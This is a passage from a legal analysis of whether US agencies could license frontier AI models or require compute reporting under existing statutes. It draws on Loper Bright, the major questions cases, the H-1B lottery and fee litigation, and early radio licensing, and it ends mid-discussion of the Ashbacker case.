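# Whether US agencies can impose AI licensing or compute reporting rules under existing statutes

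## How an agency gets power, and how courts test it

A federal agency in the United States may do only what an act of Congress allows. For this reason, the Supreme Court called agencies "creatures of statute" in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022).

No statute expressly directs an agency to license frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), collect reports on the computing power behind them, or test them before release. Officials seeking to do any of this have had to rely on laws that Congress passed for other purposes, including defence production, export control, economic emergencies, government purchasing and consumer protection. Courts decide how far those laws reach, and since 2021 the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to read old statutes as authorising ambitious new programmes.

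### Licences, reports and evaluations

A licensing requirement forbids an activity until the government permits it. A company that wants to train or release a model has to apply and wait for a decision, and it may be refused. An official can also hold the product back by not acting on the application.

A company that has to report can go ahead without waiting for the agency to read its report. Reporting takes staff time and may put trade secrets in government files.

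A compulsory evaluation gives the government, or a tester it approves, access to the product itself. The burden depends on what follows from the test. The duty resembles an inspection if the developer may release the model the same day it hands it over, but the evaluation works as a licence, whatever the agency calls it, if the developer must wait for a passing result.

Congress has written licensing laws for other risky products. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites the Toxic Substances Control Act, which bars anyone from manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a list of the chemicals already in use, and any chemical not on the list is new. To license AI under existing law, an agency would need to find similar authority in a statute that Congress wrote about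 something else.

### Who can sue, and when

Federal courts hear only real disputes, so a claimant must have standing, which requires a concrete and imminent injury that is traceable to the challenged conduct and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy. The injury can be small relative to the policy. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), six states challenged a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The U.S. Supreme Court found that Missouri had standing because a public corporation the state had created to service loans stood to lose an estimated $44 million a year in fees. One claimant with standing is enough, so the Court did not consider whether the other five states had it.

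Anyone whom a rule directly regulates can more easily show the injury needed to sue. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court saw "little question" that a rule injured states by requiring them to regulate power plants more strictly. An AI developer that had to apply for a licence would be in much the same position.

The claimant also needs a final agency action to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, limits review to "final agency action for which there is no other adequate remedy" unless another statute provides for review. Courts review preliminary steps only when they review the final action. A claimant therefore can't normally sue over a draft rule that an agency has published for comment, and if the agency never finishes the rule, a court may never review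 it.

Once a case is properly in court, an agency cannot easily end it by promising not to enforce the challenged rule. In *West Virginia*, the EPA told the Supreme Court that it did not intend to enforce the old rule and was writing a new one. The Court decided the case anyway, because the government still defended the approach as legal and never said it would not use it again.

### The best reading of the statute

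For forty years, the 1984 decision in *Chevron* gave agencies an advantage in court when a statute was vague. A court first asked whether Congress had settled the precise point. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even when the judges would have read the words differently. Federal courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024).

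In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. The case arose from a National Marine Fisheries Service rule, but the Court based its reasoning on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice Roberts concluded that every statute has a best reading and that courts must find it, even when the ambiguity concerns the limits of the agency's own power.

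Agencies keep some advantages in court. Judges may still learn from an agency's interpretation, especially one issued around the time the statute was enacted and unchanged since. They also still review an agency's fact-finding and policy choices with deference. And Congress can give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of the Court's examples is a reporting duty that requires nuclear operators to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, "as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". When a statute delegates discretion in this way, a court determines the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

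Courts no longer uphold an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with small electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy, which had statutory power to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", defined the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were too powerful to be small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, and upheld the rule under *Chevron*. Today a judge who found that the statute did not delegate the question to the department would choose whichever definition was more faithful to the statute.

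Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, predicted that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain the development of AI. The same paper argues that she somewhat overstated the point, since an express instruction to an agency to define "frontier model" would survive the decision. That is right, but it helps an agency only if Congress gives the instruction. The loss of deference matters a great deal for an agency that reads AI into an existing statute for the first time.

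### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, courts apply a harder test when an agency claims authority of vast economic or political significance. The agency must show clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. Four cases between 2021 and 2023 did the most to shape the doctrine.

The earliest, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), concerned evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress had imposed a 120-day ban covering housing with federal support and let it lapse in July 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then imposed its own ban, at first on all residential property nationwide. It relied on a 1944 provision that allows measures "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states and lists examples such as fumigation and pest extermination.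 By August 2021 the ban covered at least 80% of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The majority called the provision a "wafer-thin reed" for such a power and asked whether the government's reading would also let the CDC order free grocery delivery to the homes of the sick.

Five months later, in *National Federation of Independent Business*, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked an emergency rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The rule told employers with at least 100 workers to require vaccination, or else weekly tests and masks, and it covered some 84 million people. OSHA's statute concerns safety at work. The Court reasoned that people face COVID-19 everywhere, so the rule was a public health measure of a kind OSHA had never adopted in its half century of existence.

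The Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test mandate by a vote of 6–3. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Nixes OSHA Vaccine-Or-Test Mandate But Okays Healthcare Worker Vaccine Mandate* reports that on the same day the justices voted 5–4 to let a stricter vaccine requirement take effect for staff at health facilities in the Medicare and Medicaid programmes. There, the health department was regulating health care in facilities that took part in its own programmes. So a large and unwelcome mandate can survive if it is close to the agency's ordinary work, though the one-vote margin makes that hard to count on.

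A majority of the Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia*. The EPA could set emission limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and until 2015 it had always based those limits on equipment and practices that made a plant run more cleanly. Its Clean Power Plan instead assumed that the country would shift generation from coal to gas and renewables, cutting coal's share of electricity from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. No coal plant could meet the limits just by installing better equipment. The Court held, 6–3, that Congress had not clearly authorized this. It reasoned that the EPA had claimed a transformative power under a rarely used gap-filling provision, and had used it to adopt a programme much like the cap-and-trade bills that Congress had repeatedly rejected.

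*Biden v. Nebraska*, decided a year later, concerned a 2003 law that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency. Earlier secretaries had used it for narrow adjustments, such as excusing some students from repaying excess grants. The Secretary's plan to cancel student loans would have wiped out the debts of 20 million borrowers and reduced those of 23 million more. The Supreme Court read "modify" to mean moderate change and found that the Secretary had rewritten the statute. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds Biden Administration’s Mass Student Loan-Cancellation Program Unlawful*, the decision rested mainly on that reading of the text, with the major questions doctrine as further support.

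Four signs count against an agency in these opinions. The first is economic size, which the justices measured with whatever figure was available: the number of people covered, the dollars cancelled, or the nearly $50 billion in federal rent aid as a rough proxy for the cost of the eviction ban. The second is novelty, on the theory that an agency that has gone decades without using a claimed power probably never had it. The third is reliance on an old or obscure provision. The fourth is a record of Congress considering the same policy and declining to adopt it.

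Other facts mattered in particular cases. The EPA had admitted that electricity transmission and storage was outside its traditional expertise. The CDC had attached criminal penalties to its ban, and the only limit it could name on its claimed power was its own view of what was necessary.

No single sign is essential, and nobody knows exactly how much each one counts. The student loan law, for example, was fairly recent, and Congress had written it for emergencies. Congress's silence can also be hard to interpret. Justice Breyer, dissenting in the eviction case, pointed out that Congress had once extended the CDC's own ban for a month, which does not suggest strong opposition. *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers about Major Questions*, an essay from the Cato Institute, argues that the majority paid too little attention to the statute, considered "majorness" first, and left lower courts with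 little guidance. In the eviction and loan cases, the justices started with the text.

Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) warned that even a new digital regulator deliberately created by Congress might spend years unsure which of its powers would hold up. The paper quotes Justice Gorsuch's separate test in *West Virginia*, which asks partly whether a rule would require "billions of dollars in spending by private persons or entities". It also quotes Justice Kagan's reply that Congress writes broad clauses so that an expert agency can deal with big new problems. Her argument is serious and fits a fast-moving technology rather well, but she made it in a dissent. The paper also suggested that the doctrine might be a partisan tool, since the Court had so far used it only against Biden administration policies. That suspicion is harder to hold now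 that the Court has also rejected President Trump's emergency tariffs, in 2026.

### Procedure and reasons

Even when an agency has the power to issue a rule, a court can strike it down because of how the agency issued it. For most binding rules, the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final text and then usually wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. This process takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months. The agency may skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did in October 2023, when it waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

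Under the APA, courts also set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", so in practice the agency must show reasoned decision-making. Judges are more forgiving on this than on questions of law. They ask whether the agency thought the matter through and leave the policy choice to it.

If the agency loses, the usual remedy is vacatur, an order that sets the rule aside. Timing can matter as much as the result. A trial court vacated the eviction ban in May 2021 but suspended its own order during the appeal, so the CDC kept a ban in force until late August, except for a gap of a few days. By contrast, the Supreme Court suspended OSHA's vaccine rule less than ten weeks after publication, before any final judgment, because it found that the challengers were likely to win.

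### Compute thresholds

Any rule about frontier models has to specify which models it covers, and the usual measure has been the amount of computation used in training. Computation is counted in operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. "Integer" operations work on whole numbers, and "floating-point" operations work on numbers stored as a string of digits plus the position of the point. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over and over, so the count gets very large. At 10^15 operations a second, a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about 116 days.

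President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used 10^26, and its final version added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. When the American drafters chose 10^26, the most capable models had used about half that or less, so they meant the threshold to cover the next generation.

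Regulators like compute because they can measure and verify it, and because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model.

A compute threshold measures risk only indirectly, using compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build a highly capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Export officials had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they defined supercomputers by theoretical operations per second and ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding the cutoff. The Clinton administration revised the number repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became useless. An AI threshold will also need regular revision, so it matters who has the legal power to revise it.

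### A licence for training above 10^26 operations

Suppose the Commerce Department requires a federal licence for any training run above 10^26 operations. For authority it cites a decades-old clause, invented for this example, that lets it make whatever rules it finds necessary for national security.

A developer planning such a run could sue as soon as the rule was final. The court would consider the department's reading of the clause but would not defer to it. The department's best textual argument would be that Congress chose the flexible word "necessary" to leave room for judgment, but the CDC lost its case under a statute that contained the same word.

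The department could argue that the rule's economic reach is limited, because only a handful of companies train models at that scale, whereas OSHA's rule reached 84 million workers. I doubt a court would consider only the number of companies, because the power to refuse a licence would let the department decide who may build the leading products in a very large industry. The spending at stake would be enough by itself to make this a major question under Justice Gorsuch's test.

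If no agency has ever used the clause to license the training of a model, that novelty counts heavily against the rule. The clause's age and generality also count against the rule. The record in Congress is more ambiguous. Senators introduced bills for a new digital regulator in 2023, and no federal licensing statute for frontier models has followed, but bills that don't pass are weaker evidence than Congress's repeated rejection of cap-and-trade. The department would also struggle to explain why the clause covers training runs but not buying chips or hiring researchers.

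The rule would very probably fail, even if the department followed good procedure. An express licensing statute would put the department in a far stronger position, though later changes to its rules could still be open to challenge. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a scenario in which Congress creates a licensing regime and tells BIS to define and update the technical conditions for coverage. BIS starts with a compute threshold. Ten years later, someone invents a kind of system that reaches the frontier with little computation, and BIS switches to a capabilities test. A sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly approved that expansion.

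If the department required a report instead of a licence at the same 10^26 threshold, the developer would only have to tell it about the run and could start without waiting. The burden would fall to paperwork and some risk to secrets, and the department would no longer control who may enter the industry. When the U.S. Supreme Court surveyed its earlier major questions cases in *West Virginia*, it described a claimed power to ban tobacco, the eviction ban, permits for millions of small buildings, the loss of a doctor's licence, and the vaccine rule. None was a bare duty to supply information. A court could still strike down a reporting rule, and the department would still need a statute that covers the information it wants. Its argument would be much stronger under a clause that expressly allows the government to collect information from industry, which was the basis for the Commerce Department's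 2024 proposal on reporting large training runs.

To require an evaluation, the department would have to show that its statute lets it not only ask questions but also demand access to the model, or order the developer to run tests and produce new results. If it also made the developer wait for approval, it would have to defend the requirement as a licence.

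## H-1B visas: changing who gets a capped benefit

Officials have recently reshaped the H-1B skilled-worker visa programme without a new statute. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) changed how it chooses who gets a limited number of these visas, and President Trump added a $100,000 charge for many of them. The new selection method is in force, but courts have blocked the charge. An agency that wanted to control access to frontier models would have to show that its rule was more like the selection method than the charge.

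### The cap and the lottery

The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign worker temporarily for a job that requires specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The worker can normally stay for up to six years. Congress created the programme in its present form in 1990. Employers petition U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that handles immigration applications.

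Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with an advanced degree from an American university. Universities and certain research organisations may hire outside this cap of 85,000. Other employers compete for the capped visas, and demand has exceeded supply for more than a decade. WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics* lists 780,884 registrations for fiscal year 2024, the highest total in the six years covered, and 358,737 for 2026. USCIS selected 120,141 of the 343,981 eligible registrations for 2026, or about 35%. It selects more people than there are visas because some employers never file a petition and some petitions fail.

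The statute directs officials to issue the visas "in the order in which petitions are filed". This would work if petitions arrived gradually, but employers all filed at the start of the season, and USCIS received more petitions at once than it had visas to give. DHS argued in 2019 that following the exact order of filing, down to the second, would be absurd, because a delay in deciding one petition would hold up every petition behind it.

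DHS therefore wrote regulations under which all filings within a certain period count as simultaneous and USCIS chooses among them at random. Since 2020 employers have first had to register each worker electronically, and they may file a petition only for a worker whose registration USCIS selects. Some companies worked together to register the same person several times, and for fiscal year 2024 more than half of the eligible registrations were for people with multiple entries. In February 2024 DHS changed the lottery to select people instead of registrations, so extra registrations no longer improved a person's chances.

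Two federal trial courts upheld the main parts of this system. In *Walker Macy v. USCIS* (2017), a court in Oregon upheld the random lottery because it found the word "filed" ambiguous and concluded that Congress had left USCIS to decide how to handle simultaneous petitions. The judge noted that processing petitions "in order" could be just as arbitrary when far too many arrive on the same day. In *Liu v. Mayorkas* (2022), a court in Washington, D.C. upheld the registration requirement. It reasoned that registration is a procedural step before filing and so doesn't conflict with the statute's instruction about the order of petitions.

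Neither court had to consider a preference for higher pay. Both also ruled before *Loper Bright*, when agencies still had the benefit of *Chevron*.

### Four entries for the highest wage level

On 29 December 2025 DHS replaced the equal lottery with a weighted one, which took effect in time for the March 2026 draw. *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) bases the weights on the four wage levels that the Department of Labor sets for each occupation and area. A worker whose pay reaches level IV is entered in the pool four times, a worker at level III three times, at level II twice and at level I once. USCIS can select each person only once.

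The levels compare a worker's pay with that of others in the same occupation and area. According to Mondaq's *Wage-Based Weighted H-1B Selection Process For The 2026 Lottery Implemented*, level I corresponds to the 17th percentile of wages for the occupation and level IV to the 67th. Commenters on the proposal pointed out that a specialised surgeon earning $300,000 could therefore be at level I, with one entry, while a landscape architect earning $36,000 could be at level IV, with four. DHS replied that pay is still generally a reasonable proxy for skill.

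If ten people register at each level, the level IV group has 40 entries, level III has 30, level II has 20 and level I has 10, for a total of 100. On the first draw, each level IV applicant has a 4% chance and each level I applicant has a 1% chance. In an equal lottery, each of the forty people would have a 2.5% chance.

USCIS then removes all of the winner's entries from the pool. If a level IV applicant wins the first place, 96 entries remain, so a level I applicant's chance on the next draw rises to 1 in 96. The advantage of high pay therefore shrinks as USCIS fills more places. With ten places for the forty people, a level IV applicant would have roughly a 38% chance of getting one and a level I applicant about 11%, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1.

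Mondaq's *Major H-1B Visa Changes*, an alert from the law firm Akin, gives estimates for the real lottery:

| Wage level | Entries per person | Chance on the first draw in the example | Estimated real chance of selection | Change from the equal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | 4 | 4% | 61% | up 107% |
| III | 3 | 3% | 46% | up 55% |
| II | 2 | 2% | 31% | up 3% |
| I | 1 | 1% | 15% | down 48% |

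These estimates keep the four-to-one ratio of the entries almost exactly, which suggests that they don't account for winners leaving the pool, so the true gap is probably narrower. The estimates also imply that about 30% of applicants would have won under the old system. The Miami Herald has since reported that properly submitted registrations fell by 38.5% to 211,600 for fiscal year 2027, the first year of the weighted draw. If USCIS selected about as many people as before, applicants at every level had better odds than the table suggests.

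It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the new lottery, because employers also faced the $100,000 charge when they registered that March. USCIS, however, took the fall as a sign that abuse of the programme was over.

### Whether the statute allows a wage preference

In its 2019 rule on registration, DHS said that selecting workers on bases such as salary would require Congress to change the statute. It reconsidered in 2020, and in January 2021 it published a rule that would have ranked registrations by wage level and selected from the top down. DHS expected that workers at level I would probably not be selected.

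A federal court in California set that rule aside in September 2021 because the acting Secretary of Homeland Security had not been validly appointed. The judge didn't decide whether the statute permits selection by wage, and DHS withdrew the rule that December. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on the 2025 version.

Congress required petitions to be taken in the order they are filed, but it did not define "file", explain what to do with petitions that arrive together, or mention a lottery. DHS argues that if it could fill this gap with a random selection, it can also fill it with a weighted one that serves the programme's purpose of bringing in highly skilled workers. It also relies on its general powers to administer immigration law and to prescribe how employers petition.

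Critics who commented on the proposal replied that pay has nothing to do with the order of filing. They accepted that a random lottery was permissible but saw no basis in the statute for preferring some qualified workers to others. They argued that Congress had set a bachelor's degree as the minimum standard for qualifying jobs and had not required seniority. They also cited the department's position in 2019. Four days after DHS published its proposal, senators from both parties introduced a bill to authorize selection by wage, which critics said would be unnecessary if DHS already had the power. DHS answered that bills that fail to pass are poor evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, and quoted a 1969 Supreme Court decision to that effect.

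*Loper Bright* makes DHS's case harder because DHS repeatedly defends its reading as "reasonable", which is no longer enough. Its better argument is that the statute delegates the choice to DHS, though DHS's reversal since 2019 weakens that claim.

A critic could also object that DHS created the gap it claims the power to fill. Petitions count as simultaneous partly because DHS opens a registration window and treats everyone who registers during it alike. But without a window, employers would go back to filing all at once on the first day, and USCIS would still need some way to choose among them.

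The weighted lottery looks somewhat more likely to survive a legal challenge than not. It doesn't change the number of visas or who qualifies for one, and it doesn't exclude anyone. The 2021 version would have been harder to defend, because a ranking that leaves level I workers with almost no chance works much like a minimum wage for the visa, and Congress did not set the minimum that high.

### Three rulings on the $100,000 charge

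President Trump announced the charge in Proclamation 10973 on 19 September 2025, and it took effect two days later. Employers had previously paid between $960 and $7,595 in fees per petition. The proclamation required a further $100,000 for each new worker coming from abroad, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security granted a waiver in the national interest. The charge applied even to universities, which are outside the annual cap.

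The President relied mainly on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act. Under that section, a President who finds that the entry of a group of foreigners would harm the country's interests may suspend their entry or impose "any restrictions he may deem to be appropriate". In the proclamation, the President argued that employers were using H-1B workers to replace Americans at lower pay.

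The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and the Association of American Universities sued in Washington, D.C., and lost. Judge Howell (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, held that Congress had expressly given the President broad power over entry and that the charge was a lawful use of it. She relied on *Trump v. Hawaii*, a 2018 case about an earlier entry restriction, in which the Supreme Court said that section 212(f) "exudes deference to the President in every clause". On this view, the President decides whether H-1B workers help or harm the economy. Mondaq's *H-1B Program Update* notes that Howell accepted the proclamation's economic claims without weighing the evidence against them, and required only a rational connection between the charge and a legitimate aim.

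In Boston, twenty states won the opposite result in June 2026. The government first argued that courts cannot review visa decisions. Judge Sorokin (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, rejected this because the states were challenging a general policy, not the refusal of a particular visa. He then held that the charge was a tax Congress had not authorized, as *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) reports. He also found that the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking procedures, and he vacated the policy nationwide.

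Judge Howell asked whether the text lets the President restrict entry, and treated the payment as a kind of restriction. Judge Sorokin asked whether the same text lets the President raise money. Congress had already set several H-1B fees, including a $1,500 filing fee and a $500 fraud-prevention fee, and had let DHS set others at a level that covers the cost of its services. Congress did not set the $100,000 charge, and the charge is not based on the cost of those services.

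Howell has the plainer reading of section 212(f) taken alone, because "any restrictions" is a very broad phrase. But her reading has no obvious limit. If a payment counts as a restriction, the President could charge a million dollars for a visa or auction the visas, and the fee limits that Congress wrote would mean little. Sorokin's approach avoids that result. It also gained support after Howell ruled, when the Supreme Court held in 2026 that the emergency powers statute does not authorize tariffs.

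In the third ruling, *Global Nurse Force v. Trump*, on 30 September 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam in California barred the agencies from enforcing the charge until they complied with the APA's rulemaking requirements. Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle* quotes his finding that the agencies "set their own criteria" for administering the charge and granting exceptions. He also found that they had not considered alternatives or the interests of employers who had relied on the existing system.

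Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reported that Gilliam vacated the policies. But the passage of the order quoted in Financial Express' *Huge relief for Indian H-1B workers* calls it a preliminary injunction, which applies only while the case continues.

Gilliam and Howell disagree about what the agencies did. Howell described their work as "limited, ministerial" steps to carry out the President's order, so she saw no separate violation of the APA. The record in Sorokin's opinion fits Gilliam's description better. USCIS issued a memorandum the day after the proclamation. A month later it published a web page explaining which petitions required the payment, including petitions for people already in the United States if USCIS found them ineligible to change their status or extend their stay. The agency had to make real choices about which petitions to cover, and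 it made them without seeking public comment.

### Where the charge stands now

Employers do not currently have to pay the $100,000 H-1B charge. President Trump extended it in September 2026 to 21 September 2027, but the Boston and California orders prevent the agencies from collecting it. According to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), USCIS says that DHS intends to collect it if the courts lift the orders.

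All three cases are on appeal. The D.C. Circuit, which is reviewing Howell's decision, heard argument in March 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. The First Circuit is reviewing Sorokin's decision and in July refused to suspend it during the appeal, because the government had not shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta, 2026, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). The government appealed Gilliam's order to the Ninth Circuit on 9 October. Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026) reports that officials think the dispute may reach the Supreme Court.

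DHS is trying to reach a similar result by a different legal route. In August 2026 it proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for every petition under the cap (USCIS, *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*, 2026). The comment period closed on 24 September, and DHS has not yet issued a final rule.

This time the department relies on its own power to set fees instead of the President's power over entry. The statute lets DHS charge enough to recover the full costs of its adjudication and naturalization services, including those it provides free to asylum applicants, so an H-1B fee can lawfully pay for more than the work on a single petition. But the proposal goes much further. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026) puts the expected revenue at $8.8 billion a year, roughly the fee multiplied by all 85,000 visas. The money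 would support work across several agencies, including immigration enforcement and the Department of Labor.

DHS has taken public comments, which deals with the most obvious defect that Gilliam found. Sorokin's objection is harder to answer because a court would have to decide how much of that $8.8 billion pays for services that the fee clause covers, and whether the rest is a tax.

### Ranking applicants and adding a condition

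Congress created the H-1B visa and limited the number available, so some applicants have to lose. DHS's weighted lottery works within that scheme and changes who is likely to lose. The $100,000 charge adds a condition of entry that Congress did not make. An employer could meet every requirement in the statute, win a place in the lottery and still be unable to bring the worker in without paying.

That distinction is useful, but it doesn't decide every case, so courts still have to read the statute. An agency's ranking can favor some applicants so heavily that it excludes others, as DHS's nearly did in 2021. The agency can also lack the power to use a particular criterion. And Congress can authorize officials to add conditions, as Howell thinks it did in section 212(f).

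A ruling on student visas shows how a court may test an agency's changes to an existing programme. In July 2026 DHS issued a rule that would have admitted foreign students for no more than four years at a time and restricted changes of field and further degrees. Judge Dennis Saylor vacated it in November, even though DHS had taken public comments on it. He found that the academic restrictions were not reasonably related to the nature or purpose of the student visa, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). Higher Ed Dive's *DHS’ 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal judge* quotes his conclusion that the statute does not grant DHS "such broad and open-ended authority". The weighted lottery would fare better under the same test, because a preference for highly paid workers is at least plausibly related to a visa for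 skilled work.

### What carries over to AI models

Suppose the Commerce Department decides that only 500 companies a year may use a certain frontier model, and it picks them by a lottery that gives companies with better security more entries. This would look much like the H-1B lottery, except that Congress set the limit of 85,000 visas, while the department would have set the limit of 500 itself.

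Another difference is that a foreign worker generally needs permission to take a job in the United States, which the visa grants, whereas an American developer may sell access to its model unless a law forbids it. The department would therefore need authority to forbid those sales before it could choose among the companies. Any licensing requirement would need the same authority, and the H-1B lottery cases don't provide it.

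The H-1B example could become useful if Congress gave an agency something to allocate. A statute might, for example, fund a fixed amount of computing time for researchers, with no instruction except that applications be handled in order. If far more researchers applied on the first day than the programme could serve, the agency could reuse most of the Department of Homeland Security's argument for weighting the H-1B lottery. It would still have to show that its selection criterion suited the programme's purpose.

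Under today's statutes, a restriction on access to a model would be much closer to the $100,000 charge. Howell's ruling gives officials some encouragement because it lets a broad grant of power support a condition that Congress never specifically mentioned. But section 212(f) concerns the entry of foreigners, an area where courts defer heavily to the President, and it would not help an agency regulate an American company that trains a model in the United States. An agency that charged developers for permission to train or release a model would also face Sorokin's objection about taxes.

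Gilliam's reasoning applies more easily to AI rules because it depends on the APA rather than on visa law. A President might order agencies to restrict large training runs and leave them to choose the compute threshold, the exemptions and the application process. If the agencies set these terms through memoranda and web pages, a developer could argue that they had made binding rules without public comment. The agencies would reply, as in the H-1B cases, that they were only carrying out the President's order, but that argument would be weaker the more they had decided for themselves.

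DHS can also require an H-1B employer to report a job's location and wage level, because the employer is asking for a visa and the statute lets the department prescribe what information a petition must contain. An AI developer doesn't have to petition any agency before it trains a model, so an agency needs separate authority to require information about the training run.

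## Broadcast licences and donated organs: allocation schemes that Congress created

In the H-1B programme, Congress capped the number of visas and left the agency to choose among applicants. Congress has given officials much wider power over two other scarce things, radio frequencies and donated organs. The radio cases are the best precedents for the view that a federal agency could license a powerful new technology under very general instructions from Congress.

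### Radio before 1927

The first federal attempt to license broadcasters failed. The Radio Act of 1912 put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of licences but set aside no frequencies for private broadcasting. By November 1925 almost 600 stations shared 96 channels, and another 175 had applied. The Secretary tried to fit everyone in by limiting each station's power and hours.

A court then held that the Secretary could not refuse a qualified applicant merely because the new station would interfere with existing ones, and in April 1926 another held that he could not restrict a station's frequency, power or hours. The acting Attorney General reached much the same conclusion in July, and the next day the Secretary stopped trying to regulate radio and asked stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, on whatever frequencies they liked.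 The Supreme Court later wrote in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) that, as a result, "nobody could be heard."

The Secretary lost even though he had a licensing statute, because the courts found nothing in it that let him refuse applicants or ration airtime. An official who wanted to license frontier models today would have less statutory authority than the Secretary did.

Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927 and carried its main provisions into the Communications Act of 1934. The 1934 Act forbids broadcasting without a licence and makes the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) the licensing body. The FCC must grant a licence if "public convenience, interest, or necessity will be served thereby". In the 1940s, the Act also required the FCC to offer applicants a hearing before rejecting them.

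### Using licences to change network contracts

By the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations had joined national networks, which supplied the same programmes to many stations at once. The two largest networks, NBC and CBS, controlled more than 85% of night-time broadcasting power, and their contracts usually barred a station from carrying any other network's programmes. In 1939 a smaller network, Mutual, bought exclusive rights to broadcast baseball's World Series. Thousands of people could not hear the games because the only stations in their area had contracts with NBC or CBS.

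The FCC heard 96 witnesses over 73 days and in 1941 adopted rules against these practices. No clause of the Act mentioned network contracts, so the FCC used its power over licences. It said it would refuse a licence to any station whose network contract was exclusive or ran for more than two years. It would also refuse to license a network for a second station covering much the same area.

NBC and CBS sued, arguing that the FCC only had power to stop stations from interfering with each other. The Supreme Court disagreed, 5–2. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so someone had to choose, and that the choice between two technically qualified applicants had to depend on the service each would offer. Congress had told the FCC to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio in the public interest" and had authorized special rules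 for stations engaged in "chain broadcasting", as network broadcasting was then called. Frankfurter thought that a detailed list of forbidden practices would have tied the FCC to the problems of 1934 in an industry that was changing quickly.

The networks also argued that the rules violated their freedom of speech. The Court answered that radio, unlike other means of expression, is not available to everyone, so the government may turn some applicants away. It added that a choice based on applicants' political views would be a different case. This part of the decision would be of little use to an AI licensing agency, which could not argue that there is no room for everyone, because two companies can train models at the same time without interfering with each other.

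### Hearings and general rules

Two later cases settled what procedures the FCC had to follow with applicants. In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilohertz. Two months later Ashbacker, which owned a station in nearby Muskegon, applied to move to the same frequency. The FCC found that the stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". It granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and on the same day scheduled a hearing for Ashbacker's.

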